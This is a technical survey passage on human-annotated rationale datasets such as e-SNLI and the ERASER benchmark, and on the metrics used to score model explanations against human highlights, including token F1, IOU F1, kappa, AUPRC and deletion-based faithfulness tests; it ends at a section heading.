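# Human-annotated rationale benchmarks for text classification: SNLI, SST-2, FEVER, MultiRC, BoolQ and Evidence Inference as tests of model explanations

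## What a human rationale is and how it became a test

Text classification is the task of sorting pieces of writing into a fixed set of categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) gives the example of a reviewer who calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to "waste any more words on it". The correct label is negative, and a reader asked for the evidence could mark only "extraordinarily horrendous". An explanation of a computer model's label can take the same form, a list of the words behind it. Researchers check such explanations against human marks in six English datasets: SNLI, SST-2, FEVER, MultiRC, BoolQ and Evidence Inference.

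A rationale is the words, sentences or passage of an input marked as the evidence for its label. A human rationale is one that people marked, or that researchers derived from people's annotations, and it serves as the reference answer. Some authors say "highlight" instead, because "rationale" suggests that the model has a human-like intention. In fact-checking, the usual word is "evidence".

The plausibility of an explanation is how well it agrees with what people regard as the evidence, and its faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model relied on for its prediction. If a classifier labelled the review negative only because the word "waste" is common in bad reviews, an explanation that listed "extraordinarily horrendous" would be plausible but unfaithful, while one that listed "waste" would be faithful but look odd to most readers. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully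 Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often conflated the two. They argued that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, makes the same distinction and describes agreement with human marks as a common stand-in for plausibility.

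### From training aid to reference answer

Human rationales began as a way to train better classifiers. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, were motivated by the cost of labelled data. A label on a long film review doesn't show the learning algorithm which phrases justify it. The annotator has just read the review and knows which ones do, so marking them should take little extra effort. One of the three researchers marked phrases in 1,800 reviews, about eight or nine in each. Their guidelines asked annotators to mark enough phrases to make a convincing case and no more: "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything."

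Zaidan and his co-authors used the marks by making copies of each training review, each with one marked phrase deleted. They then trained a linear classifier, which gives every word a weight, to be more confident about the original than about the copies. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. When only half of those reviews were marked, accuracy was 91.7%. For three of the four annotators they timed, labelling a review and marking its evidence took roughly twice as long as just labelling it.

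Some of their side results look more awkward in hindsight. An ordinary classifier did worse when they cut the marked phrases out of its training reviews, but it did worse still when they trained it on the marked phrases alone, so the unmarked text evidently held a good deal of usable evidence too. The annotators also differed in thoroughness, marking from about five phrases per review to more than eleven. In a few cases, one annotator marked a phrase as support for a positive label and another marked part of it as support for a negative one. In one such sentence, the reviewer conceded a film's "numerous flaws" before saying that it "all comes together". These problems do little harm when rationales are used as training hints, but they matter more when rationales are used as reference answers, because a model then loses credit for finding good evidence that a particular annotator didn't mark.

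Human rationales came to be used as a test once models could produce rationales without being trained on any. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a model to select words from beer reviews with only the star ratings as supervision. They tested it on about 1,000 reviews in which annotators had labelled each sentence with the aspect it discussed, such as appearance or smell. Of the words their best model selected to explain appearance ratings, 96.3% were in sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a model based on attention weights and 38.3% for a linear classifier. The test was lenient because the annotations recorded what each sentence was about, not why the reviewer gave the beer its score.

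Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, doubted that comparison with a reference answer was enough, since a machine's explanation can differ from a person's and still justify the label well. They showed crowd workers pairs of highlighted film reviews and asked which highlights better supported the classification. One set came from a model trained on human rationales and the other from a model that had learned its own attention weights. Workers preferred the first for 43% of 166 reviews and the second for 20%, and found the two equal for the rest. Such studies take time and must be repeated for each new model, while a set of human rationales can be reused, which partly explains why comparison with human rationales became the usual test.

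### ERASER

By the end of the 2010s, several groups were publishing models that gave rationales, but each group used its own data and measures, which made the models hard to compare. To address this, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) put seven existing datasets into one format in *ERASER* (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning) and fixed the training, validation and test splits. Each instance has an input text, a label and a human rationale. Five of the seven datasets are covered here; the other two are the film reviews that Zaidan and his colleagues had marked and a set of commonsense questions called CoS-E.

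The data came with two families of metrics. The first measures agreement with the human rationale. The second is meant to measure faithfulness, using the change in the model's confidence when its rationale is removed from the input or when only the rationale is kept. The removal test resembles the 2007 copies with deleted phrases, except that the model now selects the phrases.

DeYoung and colleagues released the test sets publicly, answers included, partly because they did not consider the choice of metrics settled. For the same reason, they called their public ranking a "results board" and gave no metric priority. In their first experiments, attention weights tended to agree best with the human marks, but the words picked out by LIME, a method described below, usually did more to move the model's prediction. Ranking the methods by a single score would have meant favoring one of these results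 over the other.

The datasets share one format, but the tasks still differ. Average text length ranges from 16 tokens (words and punctuation marks) in e-SNLI to almost 4,800 in Evidence Inference. DeYoung and colleagues found no standard model that could handle the whole range, so they used different models for different datasets. As a result, scores are not directly comparable across datasets.

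### Enough evidence and all the evidence

In the one-line review, "extraordinarily horrendous" is enough to justify the label, but the refusal to "waste any more words" on the film also expresses a negative opinion. An annotator who had to mark all the evidence would include both. This report calls that exhaustive annotation. The ERASER paper calls it "comprehensive", which is easy to confuse with the metric called comprehensiveness.

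Either way of marking gives a valid justification, but scoring a model's explanation against marks that are merely sufficient can penalize valid evidence. A model that finds both phrases in the review loses precision for the second, even though it also supports the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe a text in which "great" occurs several times and the annotator marks one occurrence, though the model may properly use another. They conclude that partial marks cannot automatically grade a method that tries to find all the evidence.

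In the ERASER film reviews, the original marks cover only about 7% of the text in the validation set, while exhaustive marks cover 19% of the text in a set of 50 reviews.

Researchers disagree about which datasets count as exhaustive. DeYoung and colleagues treated FEVER, MultiRC and e-SNLI as more or less exhaustive, and paid for new exhaustive annotation on parts of BoolQ and Evidence Inference. But Wiegreffe and Marasović count e-SNLI as partial, because its instructions accepted an explanation of a neutral or contradictory pair that stated just one relevant element. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), a report on a competition using FEVER, says that the annotators' evidence was often incomplete. The organisers then annotated the new evidence that competing systems had found and added it to the test set. These are fairly strong grounds for not assuming that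 e-SNLI and FEVER are exhaustive. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise against guessing at any dataset's exhaustiveness from its general description.

### The explanations that researchers score

Models can also produce explanations as free prose or step-by-step reasoning, but only an explanation made of pieces of the input can be compared word by word with what people marked. Three kinds of procedure produce explanations of this kind.

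Attribution methods score each input word by its importance to a prediction, usually without altering the classifier. The simplest method uses attention weights, which set how much each word's internal representation contributes to the next step of a neural network. These weights require no extra computation, but each representation already contains information from neighbouring words, so a high weight at one position does not necessarily mean that the word there mattered. Gradients measure how much the output would change if a word's numerical representation changed very slightly. Integrated gradients add up these measurements along a path from a blank input to the real one, which makes the result less dependent on the gradient at a single point.

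LIME uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It makes many altered copies of the text, records the prediction for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights become the word scores. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, point out that these scores need not add up to the classifier's output. Layer-wise relevance propagation instead uses the classifier's internal layers. It starts with the output score, divides it among the units of the layer below according to their contribution, and repeats this until the whole score is distributed over the input words.

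In their usual form, all of these methods score words one at a time. Sun gives a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" occurs in both the claim and the evidence. The match between the two occurrences supports the verdict, but separate scores for each word cannot represent that match.

A select-then-predict model first picks a rationale and then predicts from that text alone. In the version by Lei and colleagues, one network chooses words and a second sees only the chosen words. The two train together on the labels, under a penalty that keeps selections short and connected:

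$$\Omega(z) = \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_t \lvert z_t - z_{t-1} \rvert$$

Here $z_t$ is 1 if the model selects word $t$ and 0 if not. The first term penalizes every selected word. The second penalizes every switch between selected and unselected text, so one phrase of four words gets a smaller penalty than four scattered words. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weights of the two penalties.

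The BERT-to-BERT pipeline, one of the baselines in ERASER, follows the same plan but adds supervision from human rationales. It uses two copies of BERT, a pretrained language model from Google. The first learns from those rationales to recognise evidence, and the second is trained separately to predict the label from evidence alone.

DeYoung and colleagues regard select-then-predict models as faithful by construction because the second network sees only the text the first one selects. This restriction doesn't show why the first network selected that text or how the second one uses it. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that claims of built-in interpretability need to be verified like any other claim.

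A self-explanation is a language model's explanation of its own answer, given on request and here usually consisting of words quoted from the input. Earlier systems learned to produce such explanations from large collections of human-written ones, whereas current chat models need only an instruction. The model generates the quotation as further text, so nothing in the procedure ensures that the quoted words reflect the computation that produced the label. The test data may also have been in the model's training text. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) raises this possibility for the sentiment data behind SST-2 and could not rule out that the human rationales themselves were included.

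### The six datasets

The table summarizes each dataset. Lengths are average tokens per document in the ERASER release, where the two sentences of an SNLI pair are separate documents. SST-2 is not part of ERASER.

| Dataset | Task | Labels | Text length | Unit of evidence | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (rationales from e-SNLI) | Decide how a second sentence relates to a first | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | 16 tokens | Word | Crowd workers who knew the label |
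| SST-2 | Judge the sentiment of a sentence from a film review | Positive, negative | One sentence | Word or phrase | Crowd workers rated phrases; in one version, researchers merged these into rationales |
| FEVER | Check a claim against Wikipedia | Supported, refuted (ERASER omits "not enough information") | 327 tokens | Sentence | Annotators who checked the claims |
| MultiRC | Judge a candidate answer to a question about a text | True, false | 303 tokens | Sentence | Crowd workers |
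| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | Yes, no | 3,583 tokens | Passage | Annotators who searched the article; crowd workers re-marked a sample for ERASER |
| Evidence Inference | Find the reported effect of a treatment in a clinical trial article | Significant increase, significant decrease, no significant difference | 4,761 tokens | Short passage | Experts, including medical professionals |

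SNLI originally had labels but no rationales. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added them, but used highlighting mainly as a step towards written explanations. Workers had to highlight the words they thought essential and then write an explanation that used at least half of them, which helped to keep out careless answers.

Other datasets also collected evidence for purposes other than testing explanations. MultiRC collected evidence sentences to check that each question required more than one. FEVER (Thorne et al., 2018) had annotators record the sentences they needed for their verdict, because finding the evidence was half of the task. For BoolQ (2019), annotators looked for a passage with enough information to answer the question and had no reason to look for a second.

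## How a model's evidence is scored against the human evidence

Scoring a model's explanation against human marks mostly means counting words. Suppose a text has ten words, the annotator marked words 3 to 5, and the model's explanation consists of words 4 to 7. The two selections share words 4 and 5.

### Comparing two sets of marks

Precision ($P$) is the share of the model's words that the annotator also marked, here 2 of 4, or 0.5. Recall ($R$) is the share of the annotator's words that the model also marked, here 2 of 3, or 0.67. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

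$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.67}{0.5 + 0.67} \approx 0.57$$

Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so the perfect recall that comes from marking every word can't fully make up for poor precision. Token F1 also ignores whether the marked words form a phrase, so four scattered words can score as high as four in a row.

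DeYoung and colleagues also wanted to score whole phrases. They thought requiring an exact match was too harsh, since one extra word spoils the match but seldom changes the meaning. They borrowed a measure from computer vision, intersection over union (IOU), which divides the number of words two spans share by the number they cover together. A predicted span counts as correct if its IOU with some human span exceeds 0.5, and IOU F1 is the F1 score computed from these correct spans. In the example, the IOU is 2/5, or 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the IOU F1 is 0.

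If the model marked words 3 to 6 instead, the IOU would be 3/4 and IOU F1 would rise from 0 to 1, while token F1 would rise only from 0.57 to 0.86. IOU F1 also favors unbroken spans. If the model marked words 3 and 5 but not word 4, it would have two one-word spans, each with an IOU of 1/3, and IOU F1 would again be 0. Averaging over thousands of texts smooths out these jumps, but a method that regularly leaves gaps will still score low.

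Cohen's kappa counts agreement on unmarked words as well, and corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of words on which the annotator and the model agree. Both marked words 4 and 5, and neither marked words 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10. They therefore agree on seven of the ten words, so $p_o = 0.7$. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, depends on how many words each marks. The annotator marked 30% of the words and the model 40%, so $p_e = 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. Kappa is then 0.16/0.46, or about 0.35. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

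Stephanie Brandl and Oliver Eberle, in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, give two reasons for preferring kappa to F1. F1 has a higher baseline when the selections cover close to half the text, and it doesn't correct for chance agreement. In the example, a model that picked four of the ten words at random would average a token F1 of 0.34, and one that marked the whole text would get 0.46. Kappa would average 0 for the random picks and be 0 for the whole text.

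| The model marks | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | IOU F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words 4 to 7 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Words 3 to 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Words 3 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.74 |
| All ten words | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |

The choice between F1 and kappa matters most for short texts. If the same marks were in a 100-word text, token F1 would still be 0.57, but kappa would rise to 0.56 because chance agreement on the marked words would be rare. The two scores can therefore differ considerably for an SNLI pair or an SST-2 sentence, but are nearly equal for a clinical trial article.

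The ERASER measures remain in common use. The toolkit *EvalxNLP* (2025) and *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of hate-speech detection, both include token F1 and IOU F1 in their original form. But *Disagreeing Rationales* also lists some weaknesses of the measures: they use a fixed threshold, ignore degrees of importance, and give no credit for a different word with the same meaning. Scores with the same name are not always comparable. For example, *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) reports an IOU F1 averaged over 19 different selections of words from the same explanation.

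### Explanations that come as scores

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, can grade an attribution method's word scores directly. Suppose that the method in the example ranks word 5 highest, followed by words 6, 4, 7 and 3, with the other five words behind. Moving a cut-off down this list adds one word at a time, and each position has its own precision and recall. A common way to compute the area is average precision:

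$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

Only positions that add a human-marked word contribute, since recall doesn't change at the others. Precision is 1 when word 5 is added, 2/3 at word 4 and 3/5 at word 3. Each of these words adds 1/3 to recall, so the result is the average of the three precisions, about 0.76. A method does well on this measure if it ranks the human-marked words near the top, whatever the size of the scores it assigns.

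Some studies use the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the share of unmarked words wrongly included as evidence. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) adds average precision because the ROC score can be misleadingly high when annotators have marked only a small part of the text.

An AUPRC value is hard to interpret without the value that random scores would get, which is roughly the share of words that people marked, or somewhat more in short texts. In ERASER, random scores had an AUPRC of 0.014 on Evidence Inference, where the human marks cover about 1.4% of the text, and 0.357 on e-SNLI, where they cover about a quarter, so a result of 0.3 would be excellent on Evidence Inference but worse than random on e-SNLI.

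### The length cut-off

Token F1 and the deletion tests described below both need a definite set of words, so the evaluator has to decide how many of the top-scoring words to count as the rationale. For their deletion tests, DeYoung and colleagues took the top $k$ words, with $k$ set to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. Others choose $k$ in a similar way when they measure agreement. *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* (2025), for example, counts the top five words because the reference explanations usually have four or five.

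This gives the method information about the human answer. In the example, the top four words in the ranking give a token F1 of 0.57. With a cut-off of three, the number of words the annotator marked, word 7 drops out and the score rises to 0.67. The ranking is the same, so the improvement comes entirely from knowing how many words the annotator marked. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions* goes further in one of its metrics and cuts each explanation to the exact number of words marked in that text.

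Giving a method the average length of the human evidence in a dataset is a weaker hint, but it can still help considerably. Human marks cover around 1% of an Evidence Inference article and around 20% of a FEVER document, which a method without access to the annotations could not know. This puts a language model that must decide how many words to quote at a disadvantage. A model also need not rely on as many words as a person marks. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, argue against fixing the length in advance and prefer to evaluate the importance scores over the entire input.

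### Removing the evidence and keeping only the evidence

ERASER's two faithfulness metrics need no human marks apart from the length cut-off. Let $m(x)_j$ be the model's confidence in its predicted class $j$ given the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

The expression $x \setminus r$ stands for the text without the rationale. Suppose the model in the example has a confidence of 0.9 on the full text, 0.5 without words 4 to 7, and 0.8 with those words alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and high is good because it means the model loses much of its confidence without the rationale. Sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, and low is good because it means the rationale alone almost restores the original confidence. Either number can be negative. A negative sufficiency means the model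 is more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text.

A rationale can score well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness. If a review condemns a film twice, either phrase alone may support the prediction, so a rationale containing just one of them has good sufficiency. Its comprehensiveness is poor because removing that phrase leaves the other in place.

Zhao and Aletras use a different sign convention. They define sufficiency as one minus the loss of confidence, and count any gain in confidence as zero loss. The example would then score 0.9 instead of 0.1, and higher scores are better. They also normalise both metrics by the model's behaviour on a blank input.

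To avoid depending on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues also averaged over several. They removed the top 1% of words by score, then the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\left[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\right]$$

$\mathcal{B}$ is the set of five steps, and $r_k$ contains all the words removed up to step $k$. At $k=0$ no words have been removed, so that term is zero. In a text of 100 words, the five steps bring the total removed to 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 words. If confidence falls by 0.02, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 from its original value, the average over six terms is 0.23. Words removed early stay out at every later step, so a method gains most by ranking the decisive words first. Sufficiency is averaged in a similar way, but the top words are kept instead of removed.

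These percentages suit long documents better than short ones, because 1% and 5% of a 16-word sentence are both less than one word. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021), which uses the same six datasets as this report, leaves out the 1% step and rounds up to whole words. For language models that generate text, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes words in twenty steps of 5% and records whether the answer changes, rather than how much the model's confidence changes.

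### The problem of unnatural text

Removing words 4 to 7 leaves the model in the example with a six-word fragment that is probably ungrammatical and unlike anything in its training data. Its confidence may have dropped to 0.5 because the evidence was removed, or because the fragment is strange.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier was about 76.7% accurate on ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the input with a uniform value, accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the task had survived, but the original classifier couldn't use it in that form. Hooker and colleagues also built artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative.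 Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when the useless features were removed first, so a ranking that put those features first appeared to identify important ones.

Their remedy, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), removes the supposedly important parts from the training data too, trains a new model, and checks whether it does worse than one trained after random removal. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the procedure to text, including SNLI and the sentiment data behind SST-2, by replacing each removed word with a neutral mask symbol. In text, the remaining words can carry the same information as the masked ones. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", an explanation may correctly name "great", yet a retrained model can still get the sentiment from "liked". Madsen, Meade and colleagues therefore recomputed the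 importance scores after each round of masking, so that "liked" would be masked next.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, object that retraining takes a lot of computation, leaks the correct label, and tests a different model from the one being explained. The label can leak because the pattern of gaps can reveal the class, a problem that *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) traces to work on another deletion test, ROAD. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias related to how blurry an explanation is. ERASER avoids these problems by keeping the original model, but tests it on unfamiliar text.

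Hase and his co-authors reject the usual form of this objection. They argue that the cause of a drop in one trained model's confidence is clear, because replacing the words changed the prediction. Asking what would have happened if the damaged text had been familiar means asking about a different model. They object instead that a model has learned nothing from data about how to treat such text, so its response depends heavily on accidents such as the random starting values of its weights, which nobody expects an explanation to reflect. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) points to the same weakness, showing that models with the same architecture and similar accuracy can get very different masking scores. This version of the objection seems to me more damaging, because it applies even when the only question is how one particular model behaves.

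One response is to remove words in a way that disrupts the model less. Hase and colleagues compared five ways on SNLI and SST-2, removing the same random words each time and measuring how much accuracy fell. Using a mask symbol, or blocking the model's attention to the removed words, reduced accuracy the least. Deleting the words lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more on SST-2. Filling the gaps with likely words from another language model was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method, even though it might be expected to produce the most natural text.

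Zhao and Aletras remove parts of words by randomly setting to zero some of the numbers a model uses to represent each word. The word's importance score determines how many. A word with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its numbers in the sufficiency test and loses about 80% in the comprehensiveness test. To check their metrics, they counted how often each one gave a real attribution method a better result than random importance scores. The rate rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. That is a clear improvement, but choosing between the two at random would give 0.5. The check also assumes that the real method is more faithful than random scores, which may not always be true.

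A more thorough solution is to train models on incomplete text before testing them. Hase and colleagues trained models on each text together with a copy that kept only 5% to 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across the six datasets, but raised accuracy on incomplete text by up to 22.9 points. On BoolQ, the best rationales found by random search had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points with ordinary models and 31.6 with the specially trained ones. Hase and colleagues conclude that the metric is easier to satisfy when incomplete text is unfamiliar to the model, because it is easier to find deletions that push the model's confidence to an extreme. Training on incomplete text may also teach a model to make better use of whatever evidence remains, which could explain part of the gap.

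Madsen, Reddy and Chandar used a similar method, masking anywhere from none to all of the words in half of each training batch, and found no loss of performance across 16 datasets, including BoolQ and SST-2. Models trained without masking did worse on fully masked text than a rule that always guesses the most common class. The method requires control over the model's training, which outside researchers don't have for a commercial chat model. For models that follow instructions, Madsen and colleagues suggest instead telling the model in the prompt that some of the text may be redacted and how the gaps are marked.

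## SNLI and e-SNLI: highlighted words in sentence pairs

SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, consists of about 570,000 pairs of short English sentences. The first sentence of each pair, the premise, is a photo caption. The task is to decide how the second sentence, the hypothesis, relates to it. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) illustrates the labels with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". If that is true, the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must also be true, so the label is entailment. "The pets are sitting on a couch" can't be true of the same picture, so the label is contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the dogs may or may not be puppies.

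Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. According to *NILE* (2020), which describes a model that explains such inferences in prose, the workers saw a caption and wrote one sentence for each label. The three labels are therefore about equally common.

### How workers chose the words

For e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues hired 6,325 other workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw both sentences and the correct label, then highlighted words and wrote the explanation. Each training pair has one set of highlights, and each validation or test pair has three. The highlighting rules differed by label, and the last column of the table shows them applied to the dog example.

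| Label | Rule | A possible highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one word in the premise | "dogs", "field"; "animals", "outdoors" |
| Contradiction | At least one word in each sentence | "running"; "sitting" |
| Neutral | Words in the hypothesis only | "puppies", "catch a stick" |

Camburu and colleagues restricted highlights in neutral pairs to the hypothesis, both to stress that the relation is one-directional and to keep workers from mixing up the two sentences. They also encouraged workers not to highlight words that appear in both sentences. In the neutral example, a worker who followed this advice would leave "running" unmarked because it occurs in both. A model that relied on that match would lose precision.

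In ERASER's training set, each pair has about two short, separate stretches of highlighted text, averaging 1.8 tokens each. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) reports that many of the highlighted words are nouns, verbs and adjectives, and that highlights make up 18% of the text. DeYoung and colleagues put that share at 27% for the training set. The two teams may have counted words differently.

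These averages combine labels with very different amounts of highlighting. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found that highlights cover close to 40% of the words in entailment pairs but only 16% in neutral pairs. The position of the highlights also helps identify the label. Any highlight in the premise rules out neutral, and if only the premise is highlighted, the label must be entailment.

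In a select-then-predict model that learns from the highlights, the first network could learn to leave the premise empty whenever a pair looks neutral, and the second could then recognise neutral pairs by the empty premise. The model would seem to predict from the evidence, but the first network would in effect have already chosen the label. The written explanations contain even more information about the label. Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier on the explanations alone, and it predicted the correct label for 96.83% of the test pairs.

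The rule for neutral pairs also makes the highlighted words easier to find. In *LiTEx* (2025), a study of 1,002 e-SNLI pairs, premises average about 14 words and hypotheses about seven. If the highlight covers 16% of those 21 words, it covers nearly half of the hypothesis. A program that marked the whole hypothesis of every neutral pair would therefore have perfect recall, a precision of about 0.46 and a token F1 of about 0.63 on those pairs, without analyzing the sentences.

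### Agreement and quality checks

DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement among the three annotators on 9,807 test pairs and report an average Cohen's kappa of 0.743 and an average token F1 of 0.799. They compared each annotator with the majority vote of all three, which raises both figures because the annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. If three people each marked a random quarter of the words, their expected kappa would be 0 with one another but about 0.43 with their own majority.

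The real annotators did much better than that, so the highlights are far from arbitrary. But 0.743 overstates how closely any two of them agree. The ban on highlighting premise words in neutral pairs probably also raises the score, since all three annotators have to leave the premise unmarked.

Camburu and colleagues mainly checked the written explanations. Some workers had filled in a template such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which repeats the sentences without giving a reason. The researchers listed the common templates, searched the dataset for them, and collected new explanations for the 11% that matched. They also graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand, giving partial credit to those that included only some of the necessary reasons. The final error rate was 9.62% overall, with 19.55% for entailment, 7.26% for neutral and 9.38% for contradiction.

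Explanations for entailment were incomplete or wrong more often than those for the other labels, even though only the entailment instructions required workers to justify every new part of the hypothesis. This was partly because workers had an incentive to be brief and often gave one reason where several were necessary, which is a further reason not to treat e-SNLI as exhaustive.

All these error rates describe the sentences workers wrote, not the highlights, which were mainly a step towards writing them. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), suggests using the highlights to evaluate attention, but *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) argues that highlights "cannot be regarded as explanations". That seems too strict if we only want to know which words matter. Still, workers who know they must write a sentence next may highlight words because they will be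 useful in writing it.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, found that the choice of workers and the instructions also changed what people marked in two other datasets. A different procedure might well have given e-SNLI different reference highlights.

### How well models match the highlights

DeYoung and colleagues tested three select-then-predict models on e-SNLI. The label score in the table is an F1 averaged over the three labels.

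| Model | Trained on human highlights | Label F1 | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | Yes | 0.917 | 0.693 | 0.692 |
| Lei and colleagues' design | No | 0.903 | 0.261 | 0.379 |
| BERT-to-BERT pipeline | Yes | 0.733 | 0.704 | 0.701 |

Training on the human highlights raised the IOU F1 of Lei and colleagues' design from 0.261 to 0.693 but barely changed its label F1. Without that training, the model picked words that rarely matched the human spans, yet its second network predicted the label from them almost as well. The higher agreement is therefore mostly a sign that the model had learned which words annotators tend to mark. The pipeline's word choices matched the human spans slightly better, but it was much worse at predicting labels.

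Attribution methods, which don't learn from human highlights, scored closer to chance. Random scores had an AUPRC of 0.357, compared with 0.395 for attention, 0.416 for gradients and 0.513 for LIME. LIME also had the highest comprehensiveness (higher is better), at 0.437 compared with 0.081 for random scores. FEVER was the only other ERASER dataset on which the same method led on both measures.

### Shortcuts in the hypothesis

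A model can often label an SNLI pair correctly from the hypothesis alone, because the workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to use certain words for each label. Camburu and colleagues cite work by Gururangan and others, who found that "friends" and "old" are common in neutral hypotheses, "animal" and "outdoors" in entailed ones, and "nobody" and "sleeping" in contradictions. A classifier given only the hypothesis was right 67% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

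Comparing an explanation with human highlights can fail to expose such a shortcut. Suppose the hypothesis in the dog example were "The pets are sleeping on a couch", and a classifier called it a contradiction only because "sleeping" is common in contradictions. A person might highlight "running" in the premise and "sleeping" in the hypothesis. An explanation consisting of "sleeping" would have perfect precision, a recall of one half and a token F1 of 0.67, even though the classifier had ignored the premise. On neutral pairs, ignoring the premise doesn't even lower recall, because the human highlights never include premise words.

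Written explanations are harder than labels to get right using shortcuts in the hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues trained one network to predict labels from the hypothesis alone and another to write explanations from it. On the first 100 test pairs, the first network got 66 labels right, while the second network's explanations scored 6.83 out of 100, including partial credit. Highlights are a weaker check against shortcuts, because a word that a model uses as a shortcut can also be one that annotators highlighted.

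### Evidence for a neutral label

In a neutral pair, the premise lacks the information needed to confirm or contradict the hypothesis, and workers cannot highlight missing information. Carton and colleagues call this "evidence through absence". For these pairs, workers may highlight only words in the hypothesis. This lets them mark what the hypothesis adds, but it excludes words in the premise that they may need for their reasoning.

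One of Camburu and colleagues' examples has this problem. The premise describes a child laughing in a swing with a woman standing behind her, and the hypothesis says that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The worker explained, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." Two of the four key words, "child" and "woman", describe people in the premise, where the worker could not highlight anything. A model that selected all four would lose precision even though it gave the same reason as the worker.

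Some of SNLI's neutral labels are open to question. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) asked five people to label 225 pairs that SNLI counts as neutral. All five agreed on only 105 of them, and for 31 the majority chose entailment. The sample may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers deliberately included many pairs whose label changes when people see the photograph instead of the caption. But the disagreements weren't just guesswork, since people rated their confidence at an average of 4.67 out of 6 on pairs where the vote was three to two.

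The e-SNLI workers had no way to record such a disagreement. They received a label that other people had chosen and had to find evidence for it, even if they would have chosen another. Riedler and colleagues instead collected each person's label and explanation together, so people explained their own judgements.

### Different reasons for the same label

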